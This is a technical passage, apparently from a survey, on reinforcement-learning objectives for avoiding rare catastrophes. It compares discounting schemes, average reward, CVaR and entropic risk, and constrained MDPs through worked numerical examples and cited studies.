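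Blackwell-optimal policies handle both worked examples correctly, taking the precaution against the delayed disaster and staying in the safe mode however large the finite gain from leaving it. But to find such a policy by discounting, designers need to know how high γ has to be.

Grand-Clément and Petrik call the lowest sufficient value the Blackwell discount factor, and derive the first upper bound on it that holds for every finite MDP with rational rewards and probabilities. The bound is extremely conservative. For the recurring-hazard example with a 10% gain and a hazard of 0.0001, it gives an effective horizon of about 3 × 10⁶⁷ steps, when about 1,000 would be enough. Computing it also requires knowing the exact number of states and the precision of the probabilities. The bound is mainly of theoretical use, because it implies that a computer can find a Blackwell-optimal policy for a fully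 known MDP in time polynomial in the problem's size.

### Learning with a high discount factor

A higher γ makes it harder for an agent to learn from experience because returns become noisier. If each reward contains independent noise with a variance of 1, the variance of the return is 1/(1−γ²), which is about 50 at γ = 0.99, 500 at 0.999 and 5,000 at 0.9999. Estimating the average return to a fixed precision takes proportionally more runs, and each run also has to be longer to include later rewards that still matter.

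A high γ also weakens the theory behind some widely used algorithms. Trust region policy optimisation limits how much the policy can change in one update, based on a proven lower bound on the resulting improvement. The bound subtracts a term proportional to γ/(1−γ)², which grows a hundredfold between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999. An update therefore has to be much smaller for the bound to guarantee any improvement. Zhang and Ross (2021) prove in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* that the guarantee becomes meaningless as γ approaches 1, even after rescaling.

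In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley settled on γ = 0.97, an effective horizon of only 33 steps. Their agents earned points for completing a pattern and lost them if the pattern fell apart. With a high γ, the expected gains and losses tended to cancel out, making exploration difficult. With a low γ, agents ignored later losses, but they also guarded too much against immediate ones and often got stuck protecting a pattern.

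Designers can thus choose a γ that works well for training but is far too low for rare hazards. *UGAE* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2023) describes γ as one of the most important settings to tune, since small deviations can greatly reduce performance.

### Maximising the average reward

Another option is to drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step over an endless future:

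ρ = lim (1/N) × E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(N−1)] as N → ∞.

In the recurring-hazard example, the safe mode has an average reward of 1. In the fast mode, the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually and the agent earns nothing afterwards, so the average is 0. An agent that maximises average reward therefore rejects the fast mode for any finite gain and any hazard above zero, even a millionfold increase in reward with a one-in-a-trillion hazard.

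The delayed disaster has the opposite problem. A single loss of 10,000, averaged over N steps, contributes −10,000/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. The 1 unit of reward given up for the precaution shrinks to zero in the same way, so both choices have the same average reward and the agent has no reason to prefer either. This would remain true if the disaster were certain and the loss were ten billion. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that any return gathered in finite time does not affect the average. Blackwell optimality is stricter, since every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward, but not every policy that maximises average reward is Blackwell-optimal.

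If the same disaster could happen in every block of 1,000 steps, the average would count it. The expected loss would be 0.1 per step, compared with 0.001 for the precaution, and the agent would take the precaution every time. Average reward therefore suits losses that recur and permanent losses of income, but not a single large loss. (Limits on the average cost per step have the same gap.)

Even with permanent losses, maximizing average reward works only if there is a perfectly safe alternative. If the safe mode also has a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per step, every policy eventually ends in catastrophe and has an average reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to avoid the fast mode.

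Average reward can also be hard to optimize by learning. An agent that chooses the fast mode with a small probability ε at each step has an average reward of 0, however small ε is, and the average jumps to 1 only when ε is exactly zero. Many algorithms improve a policy through small changes in the direction that raises its value, but here reducing ε doesn't raise the average reward until ε reaches zero. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention such jumps as a general weakness of gradient methods for average reward.

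Researchers usually make assumptions that rule the problem out. Zhang and Ross mostly assume that, under every policy, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent catastrophes. Average reward can work very well in tasks that roughly fit this assumption. Their average-reward version of TRPO clearly outperformed the discounted version on the most difficult simulated robots they tried. That is good evidence for using average reward in long-running tasks where mistakes are recoverable, but little evidence about how it handles irreversible hazards.

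### Hyperbolic discounting

Hyperbolic weights, unlike geometric ones, fall by a smaller proportion at each step than at the one before. A reward t steps ahead has the weight

1/(1 + kt),

where k sets the initial rate of decline. With k = 0.01, the weight falls by about 1% over the first step, as it does with γ = 0.99. After 1,000 steps, however, the hyperbolic weight is 1/11, or 0.09, compared with 0.000043. The expected loss in the delayed-disaster example is then 9.1, so the agent takes the precaution.

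Fedus and colleagues show that this curve is equivalent to discounting under a constant background hazard of unknown size, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k. A process that has survived for a long time probably has a low hazard, so its distant future deserves more weight than a fixed hazard of k would imply.

Unlike geometric discounting, hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change its plans as time passes. Many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would rather have $1.1 million in 366 days than $1 million in 365. After a year, the second choice becomes the same as the first, and their preference reverses.

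The recurring-hazard example shows how such reversals can undermine safety. Take a hazard of 0.0001, a 10% gain, k = 0.01 and a future of 50,000 steps. If the agent had to commit to one mode for the whole period, it would choose the safe mode, worth about 622, over the fast mode, worth about 449. If it can choose again at every step, however, it starts in the fast mode, because one fast step gains 0.1 and risks a future worth about 620, an expected loss of only 0.062. Seen from the start, a fast step 1,000 steps later would gain only 0.009, with an expected loss of 0.038, so the agent plans to be in the safe mode by then. But an agent that restarts the discount curve at each decision will face the original calculation again when that time comes, so it stays in the fast mode throughout.

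*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) avoids this by making the value function and policy depend on elapsed time. If S(t) is the discount weight at time t, an agent that has reached time t gives a reward at a later time τ the weight S(τ)/S(t). In the example, surviving 1,000 steps lowers the expected background hazard from 1% to about 0.09%. One fast step still gains 0.1, but the expected loss is now 0.42, so the agent switches to the safe mode as planned.

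The method of Fedus and colleagues has no such dependence on time. They use the fact that a hyperbolic weight is an average of geometric ones:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ.

Their network learns values for many discount factors at once, and a weighted sum of these approximates the hyperbolic value. Schultheis and colleagues object that the resulting value function and policy are static, so they cannot represent preferences that change over time. This matters for safety as well as for modelling people, because a static policy cannot carry out a plan to be careful later.

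Fedus and colleagues tested their method in Pathworld, where an agent chooses once between several paths. Path i has length i² and ends in a reward of i, and an unknown hazard may stop the agent on the way. When the assumed distribution of hazards was correct, the hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ in the comparison. When k was wrong by a factor of two, the hyperbolic error rose to between 0.49 and 0.81. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution, it was 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.266 of a well-chosen γ. These figures measure the accuracy of the estimates, not the choice of path, and an agent with γ = 0.975 also picked the best path.

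The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, in 14 of 19 Atari games. Another agent that learned the same set of values but acted on only one γ did nearly as well, so the improvement seems to have come from learning about several horizons at once rather than from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting. Neither experiment included a catastrophe that the agent could cause or prevent by its behaviour along the way.

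Hyperbolic discounting also has practical problems. Its weights add up to infinity, so in an endless task any policy with a steady positive reward has infinite value. Schultheis and colleagues show that a steeper curve, 1/(1 + t/β)^α with α above 1, keeps values finite when rewards are bounded. The Bellman update is also a problem because it requires the weight for k + t steps to equal the weight for k steps times the weight for t steps. Only geometric discounting satisfies this. Kwiatkowski and colleagues adapt a common training method to accept any discount curve. This biases the value estimates, but they prove the bias is finite if the weights have a finite sum.

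### Discounts that depend on the state

The discount can also vary with the agent's situation instead of with time. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* starts from seven axioms of rational choice and derives a value function of the form

V(s) = r(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[V(s′)],

where a is the action that the policy chooses in state s, and the discount Γ depends on both. Γ may equal or even exceed 1 for a while, provided that the agent discounts in the long run. One of the axioms is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank its options in the same way before and after it reaches them. State-dependent discounting therefore avoids the changes of plan that hyperbolic discounting can cause.

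In the delayed-disaster example, designers could set Γ to 1 for the 1,000 steps before the possible disaster and to 0.99 afterwards. The disaster would then count at its full expected loss of 100, and values would still be finite. This works only if designers know roughly when the danger will end.

The recurring hazard has no such end, because the machine stays in the same state indefinitely. Γ therefore has to be below 1 there, and the future again has limited value. Designers can instead give the fast mode a lower discount than the safe one. With 0.98 for the fast mode and 0.99 for the safe mode, the agent uses the fast mode only if the gain is at least about 101%. With 0.99 for both, the threshold is 1%. The lower discount has almost the same effect as an extra hazard of 1% per step. But to choose it, designers must already know that the fast mode is dangerous, in which case they could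 penalise that mode directly. The same paper proves that an MDP with a fixed γ and suitably altered rewards can always reproduce the value of the best policy, although finding those rewards requires knowing that value first.

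## Risk-sensitive objectives and CVaR

Raising γ or choosing another discount curve changes how much a distant loss counts. Risk-sensitive methods keep the discount the same and instead give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. This works fairly well against dangers that could occur soon, but it does little about distant ones.

### Entropic risk and CVaR

Entropic risk replaces the expected return E[G] with

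Entr_β(G) = −(1/β) × log E[e^(−βG)],

where β is a positive number that sets the agent's aversion to risk. The exponential grows very quickly as the return falls, so low returns dominate the average. As *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains, the measure approaches the expected return as β approaches 0. As β grows without limit, it approaches the worst possible return. For small β it is roughly the expected return minus β/2 times the variance.

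CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(G) = E[G | G ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the cut-off below which the worst fraction α of returns lie. With α = 1 this is the ordinary expected return. If a single outcome straddles the cut-off, only the part needed to fill the fraction counts.

The table compares three made-up policies.

| Policy | Expected return | CVaR at 10% | CVaR at 1% | Entropic, β = 0.01 | Entropic, β = 0.1 |
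|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: always 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Volatile: 0 or 24 at even odds | 12 | 0 | 0 | 11.3 | 6.1 |
| Rash: 12, with a 1% chance of −100 | 10.9 | 0.8 | −100 | 9.96 | −54 |

A risk-neutral agent prefers both gambles to the careful policy, but the careful policy has the highest CVaR at either level. At 10%, the rash policy has a slightly higher CVaR than the volatile one. Its worst 10% of runs consists of the 1% that end in disaster and another 9% that are ordinary and earn 12, and these ordinary runs raise the average. Designers who care about a one-in-a-hundred event therefore need an α of about 1% or less.

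This dilution occurs because CVaR can increase an outcome's weight only by a limited factor. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives an equivalent definition of CVaR at level α as the expected value under the most pessimistic change to the probabilities that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it really is. CVaR at 5% can therefore multiply a disaster's weight by at most 20. Probabilities also cannot exceed 1, so a 1% disaster never counts for more than 100 times its true weight, however small α is.

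### Risk aversion in the two examples

In the delayed-disaster example, the agent can pay 1 now to prevent a 1% chance of losing 10,000 after 1,000 steps. With CVaR, it takes a precaution that costs c only if

c < min(1, p/α) × γᵈ × L.

This is the risk-neutral rule with p/α, or 1 if that is smaller, in place of p. The factor γᵈ is unchanged.

| How the agent judges risk | Most it will pay with no discounting | Most it will pay at γ = 0.99 |
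|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 100 | 0.0043 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.001 | 5,399 | 0.0043 |
| CVaR at 5% | 2,000 | 0.086 |
| CVaR at 1%, or the worst case alone | 10,000 | 0.43 |

Without discounting, an agent using CVaR at 5% easily accepts the precaution, but so would a risk-neutral agent. At γ = 0.99, even an agent that considers only the worst case rejects it, because the precaution reduces reward by 1 and the discounted worst-case loss is only 0.43. Risk aversion can at most make the agent treat a 1% chance as a certainty, which increases the weight on the loss by a factor of 100, while discounting has already shrunk the loss by a factor of about 23,000.

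Risk aversion lets the agent look a little further ahead. At γ = 0.99, a risk-neutral agent would give up a reward of 1 to avoid this disaster up to 458 steps away. CVaR at 5% extends that to 756 steps, and considering only the worst case extends it to 916. Beyond 916 steps, no degree of risk aversion would make the agent take the precaution. To take it at 1,000 steps, a worst-case agent needs an effective horizon of about 109 steps, and a risk-neutral agent needs about 218.

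Entropic risk does even worse than CVaR here. With β = 0.001 and no discounting, it raises the most reward the agent will give up to avoid the risk from 100 to 5,399. With discounting, the same β has no visible effect, because the loss shrinks to 0.43 and the exponential is almost linear for a loss that small. Discounting multiplies the expected loss by γᵈ but the variance by γ²ᵈ, so risk aversion fades faster with distance than the expected loss does.

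The recurring-hazard example is more favourable to CVaR because the catastrophe can happen at any time, including the next step. With γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 0.0001, a risk-neutral agent switches to the fast mode for a gain of 1% per step. Suppose instead that the agent must commit to one mode at the start and judges the total discounted return by CVaR at α = 5%. The worst 5% of runs in the fast mode are those that fail within the first 513 steps, and the agent chooses this mode only if the gain is at least about 24%. At α = 1%, the gain must be at least about 168%.

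Risk aversion changes how much weight an agent gives to probability, but at best it leaves the weight given to delay unchanged. It can correct an agent that takes too many immediate risks, but an agent that ignores a distant disaster also needs a different discount.

### How an agent learns to maximise CVaR

The Bellman update depends on splitting the return into the next reward and everything after it. Expected values split in this way, but CVaR does not, since whether a run belongs to the worst 5% depends on its whole return. The usual solution is to rewrite CVaR with an auxiliary threshold c:

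CVaR_α(G) = max over c of { c − (1/α) × E[max(c − G, 0)] }.

The expression inside the expectation is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below c. The best c is the cut-off q_α. In the delayed-disaster example with no discounting and no precaution, the best c at α = 5% is 0. The average shortfall is then 100, and the formula gives −20 × 100 = −2,000, which matches the table.

For any fixed threshold c, minimising the average shortfall is an ordinary problem about expected values. The only extra information the agent needs is how much it has earned so far, because a loss that takes one run below the threshold may leave a run with higher earnings above it. Designers therefore add this running total, called the stock, to the state. Moghimi and colleagues credit this idea to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). The agent learns what to do for every combination of state and stock, and the designers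 then search for the threshold that gives the highest CVaR.

Policy-gradient methods avoid the enlarged state. They run a batch of N episodes, rank them by return and keep the worst αN. They then make the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below the cut-off. This approach is simple and works with any neural network, but it discards most of the data. With 400 episodes and α = 5%, each update uses only 20.

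### Plans that the agent later abandons

An agent that judges its total return by CVaR may make a plan and later have a reason to break it. Suppose a robot uses CVaR at the 10% level and has a 5% chance of an early accident that reduces its return by 100 and ends the run. If it survives, it can make a repair that reduces its return by 10 but removes a 5% chance of losing 15. Nothing else affects its return.

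At the start, the early accident accounts for half of the worst 10% of outcomes. If the robot plans to pay for the repair, the other half consists of runs that lose 10, and CVaR is −55. If it plans to skip the repair, nearly all of the other half consists of runs that lose 15, and CVaR is about −57, so the robot plans to pay.

Once it has survived, the robot can calculate again from its new position. Paying now has a CVaR of −10. Skipping the repair has a 5% chance of losing 15, and spreading this over the worst 10% gives −7.5. So the robot skips the repair, although nothing has happened that it did not foresee. (Whether it should have planned the repair is another matter, since the expected loss is only 0.75.)

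A policy or risk measure is time-consistent if the best plan at the start remains the best at every later point. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes the extreme form of time inconsistency, in which a decision maker rates one option as riskier today but is sure to rate the other as riskier tomorrow, whatever happens in between. This can happen when a fixed risk measure is reapplied to all remaining costs at each step, which the paper notes is the prevalent approach among practitioners.

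One remedy is to hold the agent to its original plan. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) shows that the agent must then adjust its risk level as events unfold. In the example, a robot that has survived should switch from 10% to about 5.3%, the share of surviving runs that still belong to the original worst 10%. At that level, skipping the repair has a CVaR of −14.25, so the robot makes the repair as planned. Keeping track of the stock has the same effect, because it measures each run against the original threshold.

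The other remedy is to apply the risk measure at each step instead of to the total:

CVaR_α[r₀ + γ CVaR_α[r₁ + γ CVaR_α[r₂ + …]]].

This nested form is time-consistent by construction, and *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) extends policy gradients to a broad class of measures of this kind. But nesting compounds the pessimism. For example, if a loss requires two independent 5% events in successive steps, its probability is 0.25%. CVaR at 5% on the total return weights the loss as if its probability were 5%. The nested version multiplies the probability of each event by 20, so it weights the loss as if it were certain. Over a long task, an agent with a moderate α can plan for an almost impossible run of bad luck.

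In the recurring-hazard example, the nested version simply replaces h with h/α, as long as h is below α. The break-even gain becomes

g* = γh / (α(1−γ)).

At γ = 0.99 and α = 1%, this threshold is 99%, almost exactly that of a risk-neutral agent with γ = 0.9999. Risk aversion can therefore substitute for a longer horizon with this kind of hazard, but not with the delayed disaster, because each layer of the nested formula still multiplies future value by γ. The most the agent will give up is still 0.43.

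Entropic risk avoids the general problem of inconsistency if there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past rewards factor out and do not affect later choices. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) builds on this property to prove that a policy which depends only on the current state can maximise the entropic risk of the undiscounted total reward. The paper also suggests that total reward may be a better criterion than discounted reward for many risk-averse tasks. The proof covers processes that are sure to end eventually. The safe mode in the recurring-hazard example never ends, so the result would apply only if the machine had a limited life.

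Entropic risk loses this convenience with discounting. An agent that keeps to its original plan has to use a risk aversion of βγᵗ at step t, which at γ = 0.99 is less than a twenty-thousandth of β after 1,000 steps. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) instead applies the measure at every step with the same β, which guarantees that some fixed rule for choosing actions is optimal. If the 1% chance in the delayed-disaster example is resolved only at the last step, this version with β = 0.001 raises the most reward the agent will give up to avoid the disaster from 0.0043 to 0.23, which is still less than 1.

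*Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty that depends on how often the agent visits each state and action, instead of applying a risk measure to the return. One such penalty keeps the agent within a safe set for more than a chosen share of the time. When the penalty is convex, the agent can solve the problem efficiently. However, this share is discounted. At γ = 0.99, a policy that is safe for 1,000 steps and unsafe forever afterwards spends only 0.0043% of its discounted time outside the safe set, so it would satisfy a requirement to be safe 99.99% of the time.

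### Six criteria, six plans

Moghimi and colleagues use a small grid to show that an agent's choice depends on both its discounting and its attitude to risk. The agent starts in a corner and can move only up or right. Six targets lie on the diagonal, and reaching one ends the run. Nearer targets take fewer steps to reach, but some of them are all-or-nothing gambles. The agent is risk-neutral, mildly risk-averse (entropic risk with β = 0.5) or strongly risk-averse (β = 1.5), and it discounts either geometrically with γ = 0.8 or hyperbolically with k = 1.

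| Target | Moves needed | Payoff, at even odds | Best target for which agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 or 0 | Risk-neutral, hyperbolic |
| 2 | 4 | 70 or 0 | Risk-neutral, geometric |
| 3 | 6 | 40 or 10 | Mildly risk-averse, geometric |
| 4 | 8 | 20 for certain | Strongly risk-averse, geometric |
| 5 | 10 | 70 or 20 | Mildly risk-averse, hyperbolic |
| 6 | 12 | 40 or 30 | Strongly risk-averse, hyperbolic |

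All six agents choose different targets. Switching from geometric to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target but makes both risk-averse agents choose a later one. The hyperbolic curve is steeper at first and flatter later, so the risk-neutral agent takes the nearest gamble before its value drops, while the risk-averse agents, which avoid the near gambles anyway, wait for a safer payoff. Designers who adjust the discount function or the level of risk aversion without considering the other may therefore move the agent's choice in the wrong direction.

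The grid also shows how strongly entropic risk penalizes a chance of getting nothing. For the mildly risk-averse agent, targets 1 and 2 are both worth 1.386, although one gives a reward of 40 and the other 70. An even chance of getting nothing limits a target's value to log(2)/β, however large the reward is.

To find such plans in general, Moghimi and colleagues include the time and the stock in the agent's state. The agent learns the whole distribution of returns and works backwards from the last step, always judging outcomes by the preferences it had at the start. For larger problems, it learns distributions for several discount factors at once and changes their weights as time passes. In 39 of 50 Atari games with hyperbolic discounting, this agent beat a version that restarts its discount curve at every step. The median improvement was 18%. Each result comes from three training runs of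 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length. The experiment supports time-consistent planning, but it did not test how the agent handles rare disasters.

Their theoretical results are more relevant to catastrophes. They prove that if the measure of risk is smooth, as entropic risk is, and rewards are bounded, the agent's ranking of actions approaches that of a risk-neutral agent as time goes on. For entropic risk, they also calculate how much an agent loses by switching to a risk-neutral policy at step T. The loss is at most

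β × R² × D² / 8,

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards and D is the sum of all discount weights from step T onwards. With γ = 0.99, β = 1, T = 1,000 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about two millionths. An agent that begins with a strong aversion to risk thus has practically none left for events 1,000 steps away.

A possible catastrophe delays this change because the bound grows with the square of R. If R is 10,000 instead of 1, the bound takes another 916 steps to fall to the same level, but it still falls however large the catastrophe is.

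CVaR is not smooth and can fail more abruptly. Moghimi and colleagues point out that an agent maximising pure CVaR can become indifferent to everything that follows once it has accumulated enough stock. Suppose that by step 1,000 an agent with γ = 0.99 has earned a discounted return 0.5 above its threshold, and the only loss it still faces is one of 10,000. In the units of that step, its surplus is worth about 11,600. The loss would not bring it below the threshold, so the agent has no reason to prevent it, even if it could do so without giving up any reward. Maximising a weighted average of the expected return and CVaR avoids complete indifference, because the agent is then risk-neutral about losses that leave it above the threshold.

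### When the worst runs are missing from the batch

Estimating CVaR also requires samples of the rare outcomes it is meant to emphasise. If a disaster has a probability of 0.0001 per run, a batch of 1,000 runs contains no disaster about 90% of the time. The worst 5% of the batch then contains only ordinary bad outcomes, and the algorithm trains the agent to avoid those instead. When a disaster does appear, the estimate overstates its effect. If a disaster loses 10,000 and every other run returns 0, the true CVaR at 5% is −20, but the estimate is 0 from a batch with no disaster and −200 from a batch with one.

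*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated car that plans its route from a fixed dataset. A short route through three hazardous cells has the higher expected reward, but the car crashes in about 27% of drives. An agent that maximises CVaR rejects the short route once it knows the crash probability, but when it has too few observations of the hazard, it relies on a single inaccurate estimate and drives unsafely. Another agent with the same objective considers a set of probabilities for each cell instead of one estimate, and it never crashed, regardless of how much data it had. If the hazard were one in 10,000, however, a wide range of probabilities would remain consistent with the data for a very long time, and such an agent would probably avoid almost everything it had not already tried thousands of times.

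Policy gradients also suffer from what Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They demonstrate it in a maze where the agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short path passes through a zone that is guarded in 20% of episodes, and when it is guarded, the agent loses an additional 32 points on average. The short path has the best average return, but the long path has the best CVaR at 5%.

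A standard CVaR algorithm failed to learn either path. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these were never among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. In most batches, the agent had wandered about and scored −32 in all of the worst episodes. When all the worst returns are equal, none is below the cut-off, so the update is zero. Greenberg and colleagues prove that an algorithm stuck in this way can be extremely unlikely to escape. If a quarter of all episodes share the same lowest return, an algorithm with α = 5% and batches of 400 has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of escaping within a million updates.

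Their solution, CeSoR, combines two changes. It starts with α = 1, so that the agent learns from every episode, and gradually lowers α over the first 80% of training. It also learns which conditions lead to bad returns, such as a guard who charges a lot, and samples them more often, correcting for the changed probabilities. The agent needed both changes to learn the long path. With the gradual α alone, it learned the short path, and with the sampling alone, it still did not learn from its successful episodes.

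In a driving task, the agent had to follow a car that made 20 decisions per episode and had a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each one. CeSoR avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had, and it reduced the cost in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%. The standard CVaR algorithm did worse than the risk-neutral agent, even when measured by CVaR.

In this task the lead car brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. The correction might give a much rarer event too much weight, because Greenberg and colleagues limit each correction factor to between 1/5 and 5 to keep training stable. If the sampler made a disaster 1,000 times as common, the right factor would be 1/1,000, and the limit would make the disaster count 200 times too much. The method also needs a simulator or another way to control the training conditions, which *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026)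 lists as a limitation. The paper also describes more recent methods that mix a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, or spread the CVaR objective over individual steps so that every episode contributes to learning.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin work without control over the conditions and extrapolate from moderately bad outcomes to extreme ones. Their algorithm picks a high threshold u, fits a standard curve from extreme value theory to the losses above it, and calculates CVaR from the curve. In the simplest case, where the tail falls off exponentially, the average loss in the worst fraction α is

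u + σ × (1 + log(s/α)),

where s is the share of losses above u and σ is their average excess over it. If 5% of losses are above 10, by 2 on average, the average loss in the worst 0.1% comes to about 19.8. The estimate uses fifty times as many observations as the worst 0.1% alone would provide. When the curve fits badly, the algorithm goes back to the plain average.

They tested this on a financial task. The agent had sold an option that becomes expensive if a share rises from 100 to above 140, and it could adjust its holding of the share once a day for 63 days to cover the risk. The share price occasionally jumped, typically by about half. Two otherwise identical neural networks learned to minimise the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases, one using the plain estimate and the other using the fitted curve.

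On 100,000 ordinary test runs, the two performed almost identically. On 3,000 runs selected from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, the average loss was 17.49 with the plain estimate and 10.03 with the fitted curve, and the largest losses were 114 and 84. The advantage persisted when the researchers varied the training data from 50,000 to 400,000 runs. They acknowledge that it does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk. The test also covers only training data in which the worst cases are scarce, not absent. About 2.5% of runs contain a jump, the mechanism behind the extreme losses, so even the smallest training set had more than 1,000 examples of it.

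Training on CVaR with much less data may make an agent more dangerous. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained teams of five agents to defend a simulated company network against an intruder. The baseline was MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation. The CVaR version learned only from the worst 10% of episodes in each batch, which means a single episode if the batch has fewer than 20. Silva counted an episode as catastrophic if its average level of security alerts passed a fixed limit.

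The CVaR version had a catastrophic-episode rate of 0.090, compared with 0.015 for the plain baseline. Its average return in the worst 10% of episodes, which it was meant to improve, was also worse, at −6,509 compared with −6,226. Silva attributes this to training that was too short to produce the variety of episodes CVaR needs.

The evidence is thin, since the rates correspond to 9 catastrophes in 100 episodes and 3 in 200, from one training run each. The baseline also had twice as many episodes, though a variant with a different neural network had a rate of only 0.010 after 100. It is also doubtful that the alert-based measure tracks real harm, because a team that did nothing had a rate of zero. Still, the result is consistent with Greenberg and colleagues' driving task, in which an algorithm that learned only from its worst episodes had worse tail outcomes than one that learned from all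 of them.

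## Constrained MDPs and limits on the probability of disaster

An agent that maximises a risk-sensitive objective still weighs disaster against reward, and it will accept a large risk if the reward is high enough. In a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), the agent receives a separate cost signal and must keep the expected cost below a limit. This lets designers state how much risk they will tolerate. But the limit usually applies to discounted cost, so a distant disaster adds little to the total, and a policy that leads to one can still satisfy the constraint.

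### A limit instead of a price

The standard formulation comes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

among those that satisfy

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the limit.

Suppose the cost is undiscounted, and is 1 when a disaster happens and 0 otherwise. If the disaster can happen only once, the expected cost is its probability, so a limit of d = 0.001 permits a 0.1% chance. Designers can take this limit from a safety standard without knowing how much reward the agent could earn by ignoring it, but they need to know that to set a penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that loses 100 for a collision and may still choose to collide if it expects to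 earn more elsewhere.

However, the agent will take all the risk the limit allows, no matter how little reward it would lose by being safer. In the delayed-disaster example, suppose the disaster has an undiscounted cost of 1 instead of a loss of reward, and the limit on expected cost is 0.001. Without the precaution, the expected cost is 0.01, ten times the limit. The best policy is to take the precaution at random in 90% of runs, which brings the expected cost to exactly 0.001 and gives 0.1 more reward on average than always taking it.

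### How an agent learns to stay under a limit

The Lagrangian method converts the limit back into a penalty, but finds the size of the penalty automatically. If J_r is the expected return and J_c the expected cost, the agent maximises

J_r − λ(J_c − d),

where the multiplier λ is never negative. Training repeats three steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy as if the reward at each step were r − λc.
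2. Run the policy and measure its cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit, and lower it if the cost is below.

In the example, skipping the precaution has a penalty of 0.01λ, so the agent never takes it when λ is below 100 and always takes it when λ is above 100. As the multiplier swings around 100, the policy jumps between these extremes. The policies may meet the limit on average over training, but the final policy may not. Milosevic and colleagues saw similar instability when they trained simulated humanoids to walk. Even after tuning, two Lagrangian agents with a more elaborate rule for adjusting λ oscillated much more than agents trained with the researchers' own method.

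A small change in λ can also greatly change the risk. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that could reach its target through a narrow slit in an unsafe zone or by a longer route around it. The robot arrived safely in 47% of runs with λ = 16, 64% with λ = 18 and 96% with λ = 20.

Rare disasters make the second step unreliable. Suppose a policy is exactly at a limit of 0.1% and each batch has 100 runs. About 90% of batches contain no disaster, and λ falls a little after each of them. A batch with one disaster has a measured disaster rate of 1%, ten times the limit, so λ jumps. The changes balance out on average, but a long run of clean batches can bring λ so low that the agent abandons the precaution until the next disaster. This resembles the forgetting cycle that Lipton and colleagues described, except that the cause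 here is a shrinking penalty.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, controls the cost within each update. One round works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate g and a, the rates at which reward and cost change with the policy's parameters.
2. Find the parameter change x that raises the predicted reward g·x the most, while keeping the predicted cost J_c + a·x at or below d and the policy close to the current one.
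3. If no such change exists because the cost is already too high, ignore the reward and take the step that reduces the cost fastest.
4. Shorten the step if a check on the data shows that it breaks either condition.

The predictions are linear approximations estimated from a finite sample, so the policy can still exceed the limit. Zhang and Ross prove that the performance bound behind both CPO and trust region policy optimisation becomes meaningless as γ approaches 1.

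### The limit applies to discounted cost

Both methods normally discount costs by the same γ as rewards. At γ = 0.99, a disaster that is certain to happen at step 1,000 adds only about 0.00004 to the expected cost, well within a limit of 0.001. Any certain disaster at least 688 steps away would also stay within this limit. If the disaster at step 1,000 has only a 1% chance of happening, it adds about 0.0000004. The agent can therefore skip the precaution and still satisfy the constraint, and the Lagrangian method would let λ fall to zero.

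In the recurring-hazard example, a catastrophe with a cost of 1 gives the fast mode a discounted expected cost of

h / (1 − γ(1−h)),

or about 0.0099 at γ = 0.99 and h = 0.0001. This exceeds a limit of 0.1% but passes a limit of 1%, although a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. The 0.1% limit in turn permits any hazard up to about one in 100,000 per step, which makes a catastrophe practically certain within a million steps.

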